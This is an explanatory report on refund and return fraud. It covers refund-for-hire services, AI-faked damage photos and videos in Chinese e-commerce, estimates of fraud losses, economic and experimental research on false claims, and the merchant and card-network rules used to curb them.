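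The security company Recorded Future (2021) later found the same trade, describing "all-inclusive refunding services" aimed at major retailers and discussed in English, Russian and Chinese. More recently, the security firm Flare found tutorials on sale for $50 to $300 and services that kept 30% to 50% of the refund, according to SC Media's *Refund fraud evolves into packaged digital products on underground markets*. Fees used to be 15% to 30%. The work may have become harder as merchants tightened their checks, or Flare may just have looked at more expensive sellers. Flare also sells intelligence about criminal markets, so it has an interest in portraying this one as sophisticated.

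Retail employees sometimes take part. Button, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Return to sender*, analysed 128,356 of the 494,267 posts they collected from two forums and linked Telegram channels. One of the forums was among the four that Sun and colleagues had studied, so refund abuse has remained a topic there for years. Button and colleagues deliberately included discussions of "insiders", meaning retail staff who help fraudsters, so their sample can't show how common insiders are. But even a few could do a lot of damage, because a merchant's checks do little to stop fraud if the employee carrying them out is helping the fraudster.

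Organised groups still seem to account for a minority of return fraud. In the NRF interview *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), Happy Returns' chief executive, David Sobie, attributes nearly one in five fraudulent orders to them. The figure comes from the company's own data for early 2026 and could be too low, because a group that hides the links between its orders looks like a series of unconnected customers. Organised return fraud is not new. In a 2014 NRF survey of executives at 60 retailers, 78% said organised crime groups had targeted their returns, according to Fortune (2014).

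### Fabricated photographs

A photograph used to be reasonable evidence that goods had arrived damaged, because a buyer who wanted to fake a picture of a torn shirt had to either edit an image skilfully or tear the shirt. Generative AI has made both unnecessary. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had handled complaints for merchants and 13 who had done so for platforms, with one person in both groups.

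Chinese online shoppers mostly pay the platform directly from a bank account or mobile wallet, so the platform settles disputes that a card issuer might decide in America. It may approve a claim automatically if the price is low and the complaint contains certain keywords. It may also let the buyer keep the goods, in which case a photograph may be the only evidence for the claim. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2024) reported that fraudsters were already exploiting this policy, known as refund without return, along with insurance for return postage.

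Zhang and colleagues divide refund fraud into four phases of a sale:

- **Before shipment.** Organised groups use multiple accounts to collect discounts and subsidies meant for ordinary shoppers. Zhang and colleagues say these groups also use AI to give fake customers a believable history, although they quote no interviewee on this point.
- **During the dispute.** Buyers submit AI-made pictures of defects, such as mould on fruit, cracks in shoes or a snapped phone case. Some also forge messages in which the merchant appears to agree to a refund.
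- **During the return.** Platforms sometimes pay before the merchant has opened the parcel, and their chatbots can mistake an AI-generated picture for proof of a real fault. If the parcel turns out to contain a counterfeit, the merchant may be unable to reverse the refund.
- **In conversation with the merchant.** Buyers threaten bad reviews, complaints to regulators or public accusations unless the merchant pays.

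The paper's abstract describes all four phases as enabled by AI, but its detailed breakdown doesn't mark any tactic in the conversation phase as AI-enabled. Threatening a shop with a bad review, for example, already worked before 2022. AI makes the most difference in the dispute phase, where a claim often depends on one picture.

Merchants have several ways of spotting a faked photo of damage, and AI has weakened most of them. They can look for damage that makes no physical sense, and one toy merchant doubted a plastic phone case that had snapped too neatly. Such mistakes are becoming rarer as the pictures improve. One platform worker said that at first glance there often seemed to be nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people identified AI-generated images correctly only 61% of the time, and image generators have become much better since. Merchants can also search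 for earlier copies of a photo, which exposes a buyer who took it from the web but not one who generated a new image. One merchant found the same doctored picture in claims against four shops.

Sellers of fresh food have the further problem that their goods can rot on the way. A furniture shop can film a table before it leaves the warehouse and compare the film with the buyer's photograph. A fruit seller's picture of a perfect durian before dispatch does not disprove the buyer's picture of a mouldy one days later.

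Video has been more reliable evidence than photographs. Several interviewees said dishonest buyers usually could not produce extra angles or a video that matched their photograph. NDTV describes a buyer who demanded a full refund for a mug covered in fine cracks, then withdrew the claim as soon as the merchant asked for a video. A detection tool later estimated a 92% chance that the photograph was AI-generated. The withdrawal is probably better evidence of fraud than the tool's score, since a buyer with a cracked mug could have filmed it in a minute.

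Buyers can also use AI to fake video evidence for refund claims. In November 2025, a shopper in southern China bought eight live crabs from an online seller named Gao and reported the next day that six had arrived dead. Gao refunded 195 yuan (about $27) after receiving photographs and videos of the dead crabs, according to *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025). Gao then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs did not match across the pictures and videos, and shared these doubts online (China Daily, 2025). The police found that the buyer had used AI to fake the video. They recovered the refund and held the buyer for eight days in administrative detention, which Chinese police can impose without a criminal trial. Gao caught the fraud only because the buyer made a mistake that a crab seller would notice.

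### Why merchants often pay without checking

Most merchants would not have pursued 195 yuan that far. Twelve of the 17 merchant-side interviewees told Zhang and colleagues that gathering evidence took them far more effort than making a claim took the buyer. One fruit seller earned about one yuan in profit per order. If an employee costs that seller 30 yuan an hour and spends 20 minutes on a disputed claim, the work uses up the profit on ten orders, whether or not the seller wins.

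City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* describes an extreme case. A buyer sent photographs of a mouldy durian and asked for a $28 refund without returning the fruit. The seller compared the photographs with his own shipping footage and concluded that they showed a different durian. He twice made a 1,600-kilometre round trip to the buyer's city, searched the bins near the buyer's home and found the original packaging. The police eventually decided that the buyer had fabricated the images. Proving this cost the seller more than 5,000 yuan, around 25 times the value of the claim.

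Winning a dispute can cost a merchant money in other ways too. Eleven of the 17 merchants said they also had to protect their ratings and avoid penalties from the platform. A bad review lowers a shop's ranking and can cost it more than several lost sales, so merchants often pay a small sum to a buyer they believe is lying. Platform staff have little reason to intervene. One worker said identifying fraud earned no reward, and that the company approved most refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan and treated the cost as an internal loss. Others had to meet response-rate targets or had too many cases to examine any closely.

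Small claims therefore get almost no scrutiny, much as with chargebacks. One merchant described the buyer's position as a gamble with no stake, because a buyer whose claim is rejected still has the goods. A fabricated picture makes a dishonest buyer's claim more likely to succeed by giving the buyer evidence to submit with it.

### How far the evidence goes

Interviews like these cannot show how common AI-made evidence is. Zhang and colleagues chose people who had dealt with refund fraud, and those people could describe only the fakes they had noticed. Some of their suspicions must have been wrong. The researchers did not interview buyers, so the study has no account from a buyer wrongly accused of faking a photograph of mouldy fruit. Easy fabrication harms these buyers too, because a genuine photograph is no longer good evidence.

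Reports from other countries mostly rely on the merchant's account. In October 2026, a Dubai café alleged that a customer had used an AI-generated picture to claim a refund on a delivery, according to *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026). A month later, a pizzeria owner in Los Angeles made a similar allegation about a photograph of a burnt pizza, according to *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026). Both cases involve prepared food, which a restaurant cannot use once a customer has rejected it. The conditions that Zhang and colleagues describe also exist outside China. They reviewed the policies of 14 large platforms, including Amazon, eBay and Walmart, and found that all of them grant some refunds without a return.

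### How much return fraud there is

The best-known estimate comes from Appriss Retail (2024), which sells software for detecting return fraud. It calculated that fraudulent returns and claims cost American retailers $103 billion in 2024, or 15.14% of the $685 billion in returned goods. Food Logistics' *Fraudulent Returns and Claims Cost Retailers Billions in 2024* defines the fraud as a customer trying to return an item for a refund while knowing that the shop's policy did not allow it. The figures are based on returns that Appriss Retail processed, which makes them more reliable than executives' guesses. But sales records don't show what a customer knew, so someone had to decide which returns to count.

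The company's next report casts doubt on how much of this was fraud. Appriss Retail (2026) estimated almost the same total for 2025, $100 billion, or 14.2% of $706 billion in returns, but split it into abuse (12% of returns) and fraud (2%). Russell (2026), in *Study*, describes the abuse category as "excessive but legitimate" returns. About $86 billion of the total therefore came from customers who returned a great deal, and about $14 billion from fraud. The 2024 total is so similar that it probably contained much the same mixture. If so, most of the $103 billion did not fit the definition published with it.

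NRF and Happy Returns give a much higher figure for fraud alone. They asked 358 professionals at large American merchants what percentage of returns were fraudulent, excluding bracketing and wardrobing. Among merchants that track such incidents, the average answer was 9%. They also project total returns of $849.9 billion for 2025, and 9% of that is $76.5 billion. *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) gives the same figure for annual losses, citing Happy Returns, which was testing an AI tool for catching fraudulent returns at the time.

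The two estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of more than five, even though both set out to separate fraud from overuse. Appriss may miss successful fraud, since a well-disguised false return looks honest in its records. NRF and Happy Returns may overstate the problem, because merchants that track fraud probably have more of it than those that don't. Answers from shoppers in the NRF and Happy Returns survey provide a rough check. If everyone who admitted to sending back an empty box, a different item or too few items did each of these things just once, that would be 59 false returns per 100 shoppers. Even the youngest group averaged only 7.7 online returns a year, so at least 8% of online returns would be false. That supports the 9% figure only if the shoppers' admissions are true, which is improbable.

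All these estimates count the full refund rather than what the retailer loses. If a shop refunds $120 for a worn jacket and resells it for $80, it loses $40 plus the cost of handling the return. It loses much more if the customer returns an empty box, because it has no jacket to resell. Appriss's headline figure of $796 billion "lost to returns and shrink" overstates losses the most. Shrink is stock that disappears through theft or error, but the total also includes all $706 billion of returned goods, even those that shops could resell at full price. In Britain, the returns company ReBound identified £29 million of "potentially fraudulent" returns over 11 months. *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026) describes the full amount as losses in its headline.

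The long-run trend is also unclear. NRF's surveys put fraud at about 5.5% of returns in 2014 and 9% in 2025, but the first covered executives at 60 retailers and the second a much larger group of e-commerce staff. Online sales also have a higher return rate than retail as a whole. The increase may be real, or it may come from differences in who NRF surveyed and what it asked.

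## When a false claim pays and when care does not

Merchants often pay small claims without checking them, so lying is easy, but it isn't always profitable. A dishonest customer has to spend time on the claim and may lose a useful account or feel guilty. Two small models show when a false claim is profitable and when refunds remove the reason to shop carefully. The models use invented numbers, so they illustrate how the incentives work but not how common fraud is.

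### The gain from a false claim

Suppose a customer receives a $60 rucksack and reports that it never arrived. On average, the customer gains:

gain = pR − qL − k − m

Here p is the chance that the merchant or bank pays, and R is the refund. q is the chance that someone flags the customer as dishonest, and L is the value of the account the customer would then lose. k is the effort of making the claim, valued in money, and m is moral discomfort, measured as the amount the customer would give up to avoid telling the lie.

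If the claim has an 80% chance of success, the expected refund is $48. A 5% chance of losing an account worth $300 costs $15 on average. If the customer values the effort at another $15 and the discomfort at $20, making the claim leaves them $2 worse off than staying honest.

Software could do the work for 50 cents. The customer's discomfort might also fall to the equivalent of $10, because they no longer have to write the lie themselves. They would then gain $22.50 from the same claim. If merchants respond with better detection and q rises to 15%, the customer would lose $7.50.

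| | By hand | With software | With software and better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected refund (pR) | $48.00 | $48.00 | $48.00 |
| Expected account loss (qL) | −$15.00 | −$15.00 | −$45.00 |
| Effort (k) | −$15.00 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Moral discomfort (m) | −$20.00 | −$10.00 | −$10.00 |
| **Gain** | **−$2.00** | **+$22.50** | **−$7.50** |

Cheating stops paying when q rises above (pR − k − m)/L. This threshold is 4.3% for the customer working by hand and 12.5% for the one using software, so merchants would have to catch false claims nearly three times as often to deter the customer with software. Software also makes smaller claims worth filing, since at a 5% risk of being flagged it lowers the break-even refund from $62.50 to about $32. Merchants check claims of that size least, so the actual break-even refund could be lower still.

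The value of the account matters as much as the chance of losing it. Someone who shops at a store every week may have a lot to lose, but a customer who never plans to return may put L at zero. That customer would gain $13 from the lie even if they filed the claim by hand.

Flagging more claims can also deter honest customers, so stricter detection works only if it can tell true claims from false ones. Suppose the rucksack really did go missing, so the buyer feels no discomfort about saying so but still puts in effort worth $15. If the merchant flags 15% of true claims, the same rate as for false ones, this buyer would lose $12 on average by asking for the money back.

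### The gain from taking care

Nobody lies in the second model. A buyer can spend $2 worth of time reading reviews and checking measurements, which cuts the chance of a bad order from 10% to 4%. If a bad order wastes the full $60, this care reduces the expected loss from $6 to $2.40. A buyer without protection should therefore take care, because it saves $3.60 and costs $2.

If the merchant refunds 80% of each loss, a bad order costs the buyer only $12, and care saves 6% of that, or 72 cents per order. The buyer is then $1.28 better off skipping the checks, but the merchant, who pays for most of the extra mistakes, loses $2.88. Together they lose $1.60 per order.

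If the refund covers a share s of each loss, care saves the buyer $3.60 × (1 − s). That equals the $2 cost of care at a break-even refund share of about 44%. In general, the break-even share is 1 − c/(dP), where c is the cost of care, d is the reduction in the error rate and P is the price. The break-even share rises as the cost of care falls. If software cut that cost to 50 cents, care would be worth its cost until refunds covered 86% of the loss.

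The calculation leaves out the trouble of getting a refund. If each bad order also cost the buyer more than about $21 in time and annoyance, choosing carefully would be worthwhile even with 80% of the price refunded. Slow, awkward refunds therefore give buyers a reason to choose well.

### What insurance theory proves

Economists first studied these problems in insurance, where a policyholder knows the size of a loss and the insurer can find out only at a cost. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the theory of fraud into two main approaches. Economists use models of costly verification to work out when an insurer should pay to check a claim, and models of costly falsification to work out what happens when claimants can spend money or effort to make a false claim convincing.

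*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) introduced the verification approach. In its model, two people agree in advance which losses they will verify and how much one will pay the other. If two unverified losses brought different payments, the person being paid would always report whichever paid more, so every unverified loss must bring the same payment. An insurer can therefore vary its payments only by checking claims.

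Checking is not worth its cost when a loss is small. If an inspection costs $20, an insurer would spend more verifying a $15 loss than paying it. Townsend proved that, among contracts with fixed rules for checking, the best ones verify and cover large losses and leave small ones uninsured. This may explain deductibles, the part of a loss that policyholders bear themselves. He also showed that random checks can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule.

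Many shops and marketplaces instead pay small claims without checking them. A shop that does this for every claim of up to $20 is in effect offering $20 to anyone who asks, and customers who cared only about money would take it. Such policies can last only if most customers don't make false claims.

A threat to check claims also has to be believable. Picard (1996), in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud*, studied a competitive market in which insurers cannot distinguish honest policyholders from opportunists. Insurers can deter fraud completely if they can commit to auditing a fixed proportion of claims. Otherwise some fraud remains, because insurers would be tempted to stop paying for audits if there were no fraud to find.

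In the rucksack example, suppose checking the $60 claim costs the shop $10 and always exposes a lie. Checking saves money only if more than one such claim in six is false. With enough willing liars, the share of false claims should settle at about that level, because the shop would stop checking if it were lower and check every claim if it were higher. For a $20 claim that also costs $10 to check, the share would settle at about half. By this reasoning, a larger share of small claims would be false, provided that customers feel no discomfort about lying.

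Insurers can get more from their checks by concentrating on suspicious claims. *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) shows that the best strategy is to send claims with certain warning signs to specialist investigators. This also requires a commitment from the insurer. *Contract design and insurance fraud* (von Bieberstein and Schiller, 2017) reports their estimates for a large European car insurer. About 8% of claims were fraudulent, costing €51 million. Under the best strategy, the insurer would audit about 9% of its 500,000 claims at a cost of €12.9 million and still miss a third of the fraud, worth €17 million. Each audit cost €280 on average, far too much for a shop to spend checking a claim for a rucksack.

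Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy*, used a falsification model, in which the insurer cannot verify the loss but exaggerating it costs the claimant something. They proved that the best contract makes payments rise more slowly than losses, overpaying small losses and underpaying large ones. Each extra dollar claimed then brings less than a dollar, which weakens the incentive to exaggerate. The contract still allows some exaggeration, because removing all of it would sacrifice too much useful insurance.

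Such a contract works only because lying is costly. If anyone could fabricate perfect evidence at no cost, every claimant would report whichever loss paid most, and the insurer could no longer pay more to people who had lost more. AI-generated photographs of damage bring refunds closer to that situation by reducing k.

Claimants can also make checks more expensive for the insurer. Bond and Crocker found in *Hardball and the soft touch* that the best contract then overpays losses that are easy to monitor and underpays those that are hard to monitor. A shop following this approach would be generous about a faulty lamp, which it can test, and stricter about a parcel the buyer says never arrived.

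### What people do when lying pays

Von Bieberstein and Schiller point out that the standard models assume claimants are selfish and amoral, which means setting m to zero. With no moral discomfort, the customer working by hand in the first model would gain $18 by lying and should always do so. Experiments can test this prediction by letting people lie for money with no risk of punishment.

Von Bieberstein and Schiller ran such a test with 216 people, mostly students, in Munich. Participants played five rounds in groups of four, paying premiums into a shared account. In each round they had a 70% chance of no loss, a 20% chance of a small loss and a 10% chance of a large one. They could claim 0, 10 or 15 points, each worth 10 cents, regardless of their actual loss.

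Nobody checked the claims, but the group shared their cost. A 15-point claim took 21 points out of the account because of handling charges. The claimant bore a quarter of that, so inventing a loss earned 9.75 points, or just under a euro. A selfish participant should therefore have claimed 15 points every time.

Among the 72 participants with full insurance, only 21% cheated at every opportunity, 18% never cheated, and the other 61% cheated sometimes. They invented a loss 51% of the time when they had none, and exaggerated a small loss 39% of the time when they had one. Inventing a loss earned three times as much as exaggerating one, so participants seemed to respond to money, though much less consistently than the theory predicts.

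In a second group of 72, each participant had to bear the first 5 points of any loss. Exaggerating a small loss earned the same as before, yet people did it more often, and the share who always cheated rose to 36%. The deductible seems to have made people feel entitled to recover what they had lost. A third group had full insurance, but their premiums rose after each claim. Exaggerating again earned the same, and this group did not do it significantly more than the first.

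This complicates the second model's remedy. To make care worthwhile on a $60 order, the merchant would have to leave the buyer with more than $33 of each loss. Some buyers who would have reported a problem honestly might then exaggerate it to recover that money. Dionne and Gagné (2001) estimated that raising the deductible on Canadian car insurance from $250 to $500 increased the average claim by 15% to 32%, which suggests that policyholders were inflating their losses.

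*Is Investment in Prevention Correlated with Insurance Fraud* (Feess, Nguyen and Noy, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which tested care and honesty together with 956 people in Britain and the United States. Each policyholder started with $5 and faced a 90% chance of losing $4. Paying 80 cents for a precaution cut that chance to 50%. Another participant, acting as the insurer, covered $3 of any loss.

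The precaution saved the policyholder and insurer a combined 80 cents on average, but it reduced the policyholder's own expected payoff from $4.10 to $3.70. By the formula above, the precaution loses the policyholder money once the insurer covers more than half the loss, and here the insurer covered three-quarters. Yet 79% of the participants who had a choice bought it. The share was 76% when the instructions mentioned insurance and 83% when they did not, a difference that could be chance. A selfish person would not have bought the precaution, but someone who valued the insurer's money at least a third as much as their own would have.

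Policyholders learned only after suffering a loss that they could report $5 instead of $4 and keep the extra dollar. They knew that the insurer would know they had lied but that nobody would punish them, and 47% inflated the loss. People who had chosen the precaution were not significantly more honest than those who had declined it, so a merchant should not assume that a careful shopper will make honest claims.

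For half the participants, a computer decided at random whether they had to pay for the precaution. Those who had to pay lied in 47% of cases, compared with 41% for those who did not have to pay. They may have been trying to recover the cost, as people with deductibles seem to do, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Both experiments probably overstate how considerate shoppers are towards large merchants, because the money came from other participants. The stakes were also tiny. Someone who refuses to lie for a dollar might still lie about the rucksack, because their moral discomfort would have to outweigh $18 to stop them.

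### What holds customers back

Most research on real customers examines their attitudes and intentions, since merchants rarely know who is lying. Wirtz and Kum (2004), in *Consumer cheating on service guarantees*, tested what leads people to exploit such guarantees. In all three studies, the size of the possible gain had no effect on cheating, but people who intended to buy from the business again cheated less.

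The first model predicts the second result, because a customer who plans to return has a higher L. The first result is unexpected, because a larger refund should tempt more people. Personality may explain part of the difference. Wirtz and Kum found more cheating among people high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain. They also took advantage of particular combinations of circumstances, such as how much they could gain and how easily they could invoke the guarantee. The model may describe these customers better than others, many of whom probably never make this calculation.

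Satisfied customers also cheated less, as did those with stronger moral standards and those who pay close attention to how they appear to others. A merchant can therefore reduce false claims partly by serving customers well.

People who cheat usually still want to think of themselves as honest. Joosten (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Deterrence Tactics to Reduce Illegitimate Complaining*, asked 482 Dutch participants to imagine returning a hire car in Spain and inventing an engine fault to get a discount. When they chose an excuse, 35% said they had a right to a windfall and 33% said everyone exaggerates sometimes. Others said the company deserved it or would suffer no harm.

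Before making the complaint, participants read a message from the company. One group read only a reminder to leave the keys in the car. Others read an appeal to honesty, a warning about the law or a description of the harm that false complaints cause. On a scale from 1 to 5, the intention to complain averaged 2.58 after the reminder and between 1.72 and 2.21 after the other messages. It was lowest after a message describing the company as a family business whose income paid for the children's schooling. Matching the message to a participant's excuse made no further difference. Joosten suggests that any such message works by reminding people that the complaint is wrong, which they already know.

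An imaginary complaint is a weak test of this. Joosten excluded people who would not ask for a discount and 80 who could not remember which message they had seen, and the rest did not find the situation very realistic. Feess and colleagues summarise earlier work by von Bieberstein and Schiller, who found no significant correlation between people's stated attitudes to insurance fraud and their behaviour when real money was involved. They also describe a field experiment by Martuza and colleagues (2022), who worked with insurance companies to show travel insurance customers various prompts to be honest. The prompts had very little effect on the size of claims or how often insurers rejected them, although the researchers could not tell which claims were false.

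The restraints in the first model are therefore only partly financial. Losing an account does hurt a customer, but the fear of losing it depends on how likely customers think that is, and many don't know how closely merchants watch them. Effort is partly psychological too, since lying to a shop assistant takes nerve as well as time. Moral discomfort combines a dislike of lying, concern for whoever pays and the wish to feel honest. Customers feel less concern for a large, anonymous company, which may be why members of refund fraud forums advise each other to spare small shops.

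Policy has concentrated on catching fraud more than on these restraints. Tennyson (2008) reviewed research on insurance in *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud* and found that most studies describe opportunistic fraud as more common than planned crime, and consumers' ethics and attitudes as an important part of the problem. Better detection raises q, which makes sense against people who calculate, but a customer who already feels $20 of discomfort may need no further deterrent.

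Moral restraint also has limits when people can keep money by refusing to hand it over. In *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, Andreoni ran a laboratory market in which sellers could offer a money-back guarantee and then ignore it. Sellers who offered one supplied goods of the same average quality as sellers whose guarantees the experimenter enforced. But when dissatisfied buyers asked for their money back, sellers honoured only 17% of the requests.

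Restraint may also weaken with practice. In the Munich experiment, cheating generally became more common over the five rounds, even though participants didn't learn what others did until the end. This rise, within an hour, may reflect people getting used to the game. But if lying becomes more comfortable with repetition, m would fall for customers who have already cheated, and their next false claim could pay even if the first did not.

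## How merchants and card networks tightened the rules

A false claim becomes less attractive if the refund is smaller, the claim takes more effort, the claimant risks losing an account, or the merchant or bank is less likely to pay. Merchants have tried all four approaches, while card networks have concentrated on claims that banks used to accept too easily. These measures usually burden honest customers too, so the best ones burden a liar much more than someone whose parcel really went missing.

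### Smaller refunds and shorter return windows

Some retailers have started charging for returns. Zara began charging British customers £1.95 for posted returns in 2022, while returns to its shops stayed free. In October 2024 the online fashion retailer ASOS began deducting £3.95 from the refunds of British customers who returned a lot, unless they kept at least £40 of the order. Such fees may discourage people from ordering an item in three sizes and returning two, but they are unlikely to stop someone who wants to wear a £100 jacket once and send it back. They also have no effect on customers who falsely report a parcel missing, because those customers return nothing.

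Other retailers have shortened the time allowed for returns. The US outdoor retailer L.L. Bean accepted returns with no time limit until February 2018, when it set a limit of one year and began requiring proof of purchase. It said some customers were seeking refunds for heavily worn goods or for items bought at yard sales. The company put its losses on returned items at $250 million over the five years before the change.

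Economists have studied how much of the price a shop should refund. Suppose a wedding guest would pay $30 to wear a $120 jacket once, and $10 to avoid the trip to return it. A full refund leaves the guest $20 better off, so the shop can remove the temptation by keeping $20 of every refund. *Managing Dissatisfaction* (Chu, Gerstner and Hess, 1998) used a model to compare giving no refunds, refunding only problems the seller could verify, and refunding without questions. It favoured refunding part of the price without questions, which means the shop doesn't have to decide which customers are lying.

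But an honest buyer whose jacket doesn't fit also loses the $20. If one jacket in ten doesn't fit, the deduction costs honest buyers $2 per order on average. The shop could offset this by cutting the price by about $2.20, but buyers who return a jacket would still lose $20 each, while those who keep theirs would gain a little.

A partial refund also gives buyers a reason to choose carefully, but a deduction large enough to stop people borrowing clothes may be too small to change how they shop. In the earlier model of care, buyers checked the reviews and measurements only if they bore more than about 56% of each loss, and the $20 deduction is only 17% of the jacket's price.

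Deducting money from refunds can also encourage lies. A shop that deducts $20 when a customer changes their mind will usually refund a faulty jacket in full, so some customers may invent a fault. Participants in the Munich insurance experiment did something similar when they had to cover part of each loss themselves.

Strict return policies can also reduce sales. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers. Overall, lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Larger refunds and easier returns both led people to buy more, so fees and paperwork probably put some buyers off.

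In the meta-analysis, longer return windows were associated with fewer returns, perhaps because people with more time grow attached to what they bought or never get round to sending it back. So cutting a window from 60 days to 30 could bring goods back sooner without reducing abuse. L.L. Bean's limit is different because it ruled out refunds for goods customers had used for years. The meta-analysis concerns returns in general, most of them honest, so it can't show how wardrobers respond.

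### Proof, inspections and returns in person

Merchants can also make a claim harder to complete. Sun and colleagues, who studied refund services for hire, proposed a set of checks. They surveyed shoppers on whether they would mind each check and whether they would keep shopping with a merchant that used it.

| Check | Did not mind | Would keep shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming identity before changing a delivery address | 94.9% | 93.6% |
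| Investigating claims for expensive goods that the customer won't return | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| Returning goods locally | 80.1% | 86.0% |
| Providing extra proof when not returning the goods | 75.4% | 68.6% |

Shoppers were most tolerant of checks that asked little of them. In an investigation, the merchant does most of the work, for example by checking where the courier scanned the parcel and how much it weighed. Shoppers disliked providing proof because it was inconvenient and suggested that the merchant doubted them. About a quarter of those who minded would still provide it for valuable goods if it took little effort. These answers are about imaginary purchases, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in practice. Someone who has actually lost a $60 parcel may be less patient.

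Requiring customers to return goods in person is a good way to tell honest claims from false ones, because an honest customer with a faulty laptop only has to make a trip, while someone who intends to keep the laptop has nothing suitable to hand over. Forum members reported that claims failed when merchants asked for the goods at a local shop or sent someone to collect them, because staff could inspect the goods and see the customer's face. This check does not help with missing parcels, so the researchers suggested asking for a police report, which honest customers can get with some trouble and scammers prefer to avoid.

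Customers' photos and videos have become less useful as evidence since the survey. Sun and colleagues recommended asking for a video of the product with a handwritten reference number, because fraudsters then found such videos difficult to forge. AI has since made forging them easier, as the faked video of dead crabs showed. A merchant that relied on pictures in 2021 might now ask customers to return the goods, at least if they are worth the postage.

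When a merchant inspects returned goods before refunding them, honest customers have to wait too, and some lose patience and ask their bank for the money. The merchant could refund cheap goods immediately and inspect expensive ones before paying, but this would leave small false claims almost unchecked.

### Return histories and account bans

Merchants can use a customer's past behaviour to decide whether to grant a refund. A request looks riskier if the customer often asks for refunds, rarely sends anything back, or has just opened the account. Sun and colleagues found that scammers failed when they used accounts with previous refund claims or links to accounts that a merchant had closed. They also recommended a shared log of customer service decisions, so that a customer who has been refused can't convince the next employee that the last one agreed.

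Some American retailers pay The Retail Equation, a company that scores returns, to recommend which ones to refuse. In 2018 The Wall Street Journal described a Best Buy customer who returned three phone cases and learned that he couldn't return anything else for a year. Customers can ask The Retail Equation for a record of their returns, but the company does not publish its formula. Customers who don't know why a store refused their return have little chance of correcting a mistake or knowing what to do differently.

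Other retailers close accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that Amazon had banned customers who returned too much, some of them without warning. ASOS announced in 2019 that it would investigate unusual return patterns and might deactivate accounts, and it closed some accounts under its fair-use policy in 2025. The US rule that stops banks from closing accounts over good-faith disputes does not apply to retailers. In the EU, a banned customer still has the right to withdraw from an online purchase already made, so the ban affects only future orders.

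Even an accurate fraud-detection system can flag many honest people, because most customers are honest. Suppose 200 of a shop's 10,000 customers make false claims, and the system flags 80% of them but only 2% of the others. It would flag 160 dishonest customers and 196 honest ones, so if the shop banned everyone flagged, more than half of them would have done nothing wrong.

A ban hurts loyal customers most and barely affects someone who planned to make one false claim and leave. Refund services also prefer accounts with long histories and few claims. Some of these accounts are stolen, and banning those punishes the real owner. Sun and colleagues suggest scrutinizing claims from new accounts more closely and linking those accounts to closed ones. This makes it harder for a banned customer to start again, but genuine new customers also face more questions.

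### Visa's use of past orders

None of these merchant policies stops a customer from telling the bank that a thief used the card. Since 15 April 2023, Visa has let merchants answer such claims with the customer's own past orders, under a rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0. Under the original test, set out in Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023), the merchant must find two earlier orders, between 120 and 365 days old, that have no active fraud report or dispute. At least two of the user ID, IP address, delivery address and device must match across the orders, and one of the matches must be the IP address or the device.

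Suppose a customer buys a tent in January, socks in March and a rucksack in August, then reports the rucksack purchase as fraud in September. If the customer used the same laptop and delivery address each time, the shop meets the test, and liability for the $60 moves from the shop to the issuer. The earlier orders are better evidence because they must be at least 120 days old. By then, the customer has usually had time to report a theft, and the normal deadline for disputes has passed.

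The merchant can send this evidence before the issuer files a dispute, through a Visa service called Order Insight, or afterwards through its acquirer. Once a dispute has been filed, the acquirer gets only one attempt, and the issuer has 30 days to respond. An issuer with evidence against the match can decline it and take the case to arbitration. In the United States, Visa has automatically qualified some transactions since 17 October 2025, using data from Visa Secure, its system for checking a cardholder's identity at online checkouts. Visa has charged a fee for successful qualifications since April 2026.

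The rule gives issuers a reason to question weak claims, because they may now have to pay for the rucksack themselves. But the cardholder may still get the money. Issuers told Mattei and van Wezel that they wrote off the loss in 36% of such cases.

A 36% chance of payment would still deter many claimants. In the earlier model, a customer using software gained $22.50 on average from a false $60 claim with an 80% chance of success. If only 36% of such claims succeeded, the expected refund would fall from $48 to $21.60, and the customer would lose $3.90 on average. This assumes that merchants always have the evidence and send it, but many do not. Cray (2026), in *Mastercard First-Party Trust Program*, a guide published by Chargebacks911, notes that few merchants had taken up Visa's system by late 2024.

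The original test also could not help against first-time customers, who have no past orders at the shop, and worked best against regular customers, who already had more to lose from a ban. Visa extended the test to cover orders from other merchants on 24 October 2026, according to Chargeflow's *Visa Compelling Evidence 3.0 Explained* (2022), a guide the dispute company updated in November 2026 with references to Visa's rulebook. Merchant Cost Consulting, which advises merchants on payment fees, gives the same date. A customer's first order at one shop might now match orders made with the same card at two others.

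How much this helps depends on when the merchant uses it. Before a dispute, Visa can pick out earlier purchases from across its network and ask for matching details. Once the banks are disputing a chargeback, an acquirer may submit only transactions it processed itself. The October change also stopped merchants from counting a device's ID and its fingerprint (an identifier built from its settings and hardware) as two separate matches. Chargeflow found in late November that Stripe's instructions still required all the past orders to have gone through Stripe. The rule is only six weeks old, so it is too early to say whether it has reduced false claims.

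The test can misjudge honest cardholders. A teenager who uses a parent's tablet and card without permission will match the parent's device, IP address and delivery address. If the parent didn't notice two similar purchases months ago, those count as a history of good orders, although the parent never approved them. Visa's rule only decides whether the merchant or the issuer bears the loss, and doesn't change the legal limit on an American cardholder's liability for unauthorised use. But a bank that sees two matching orders may be harder to persuade that the purchase was unauthorised.

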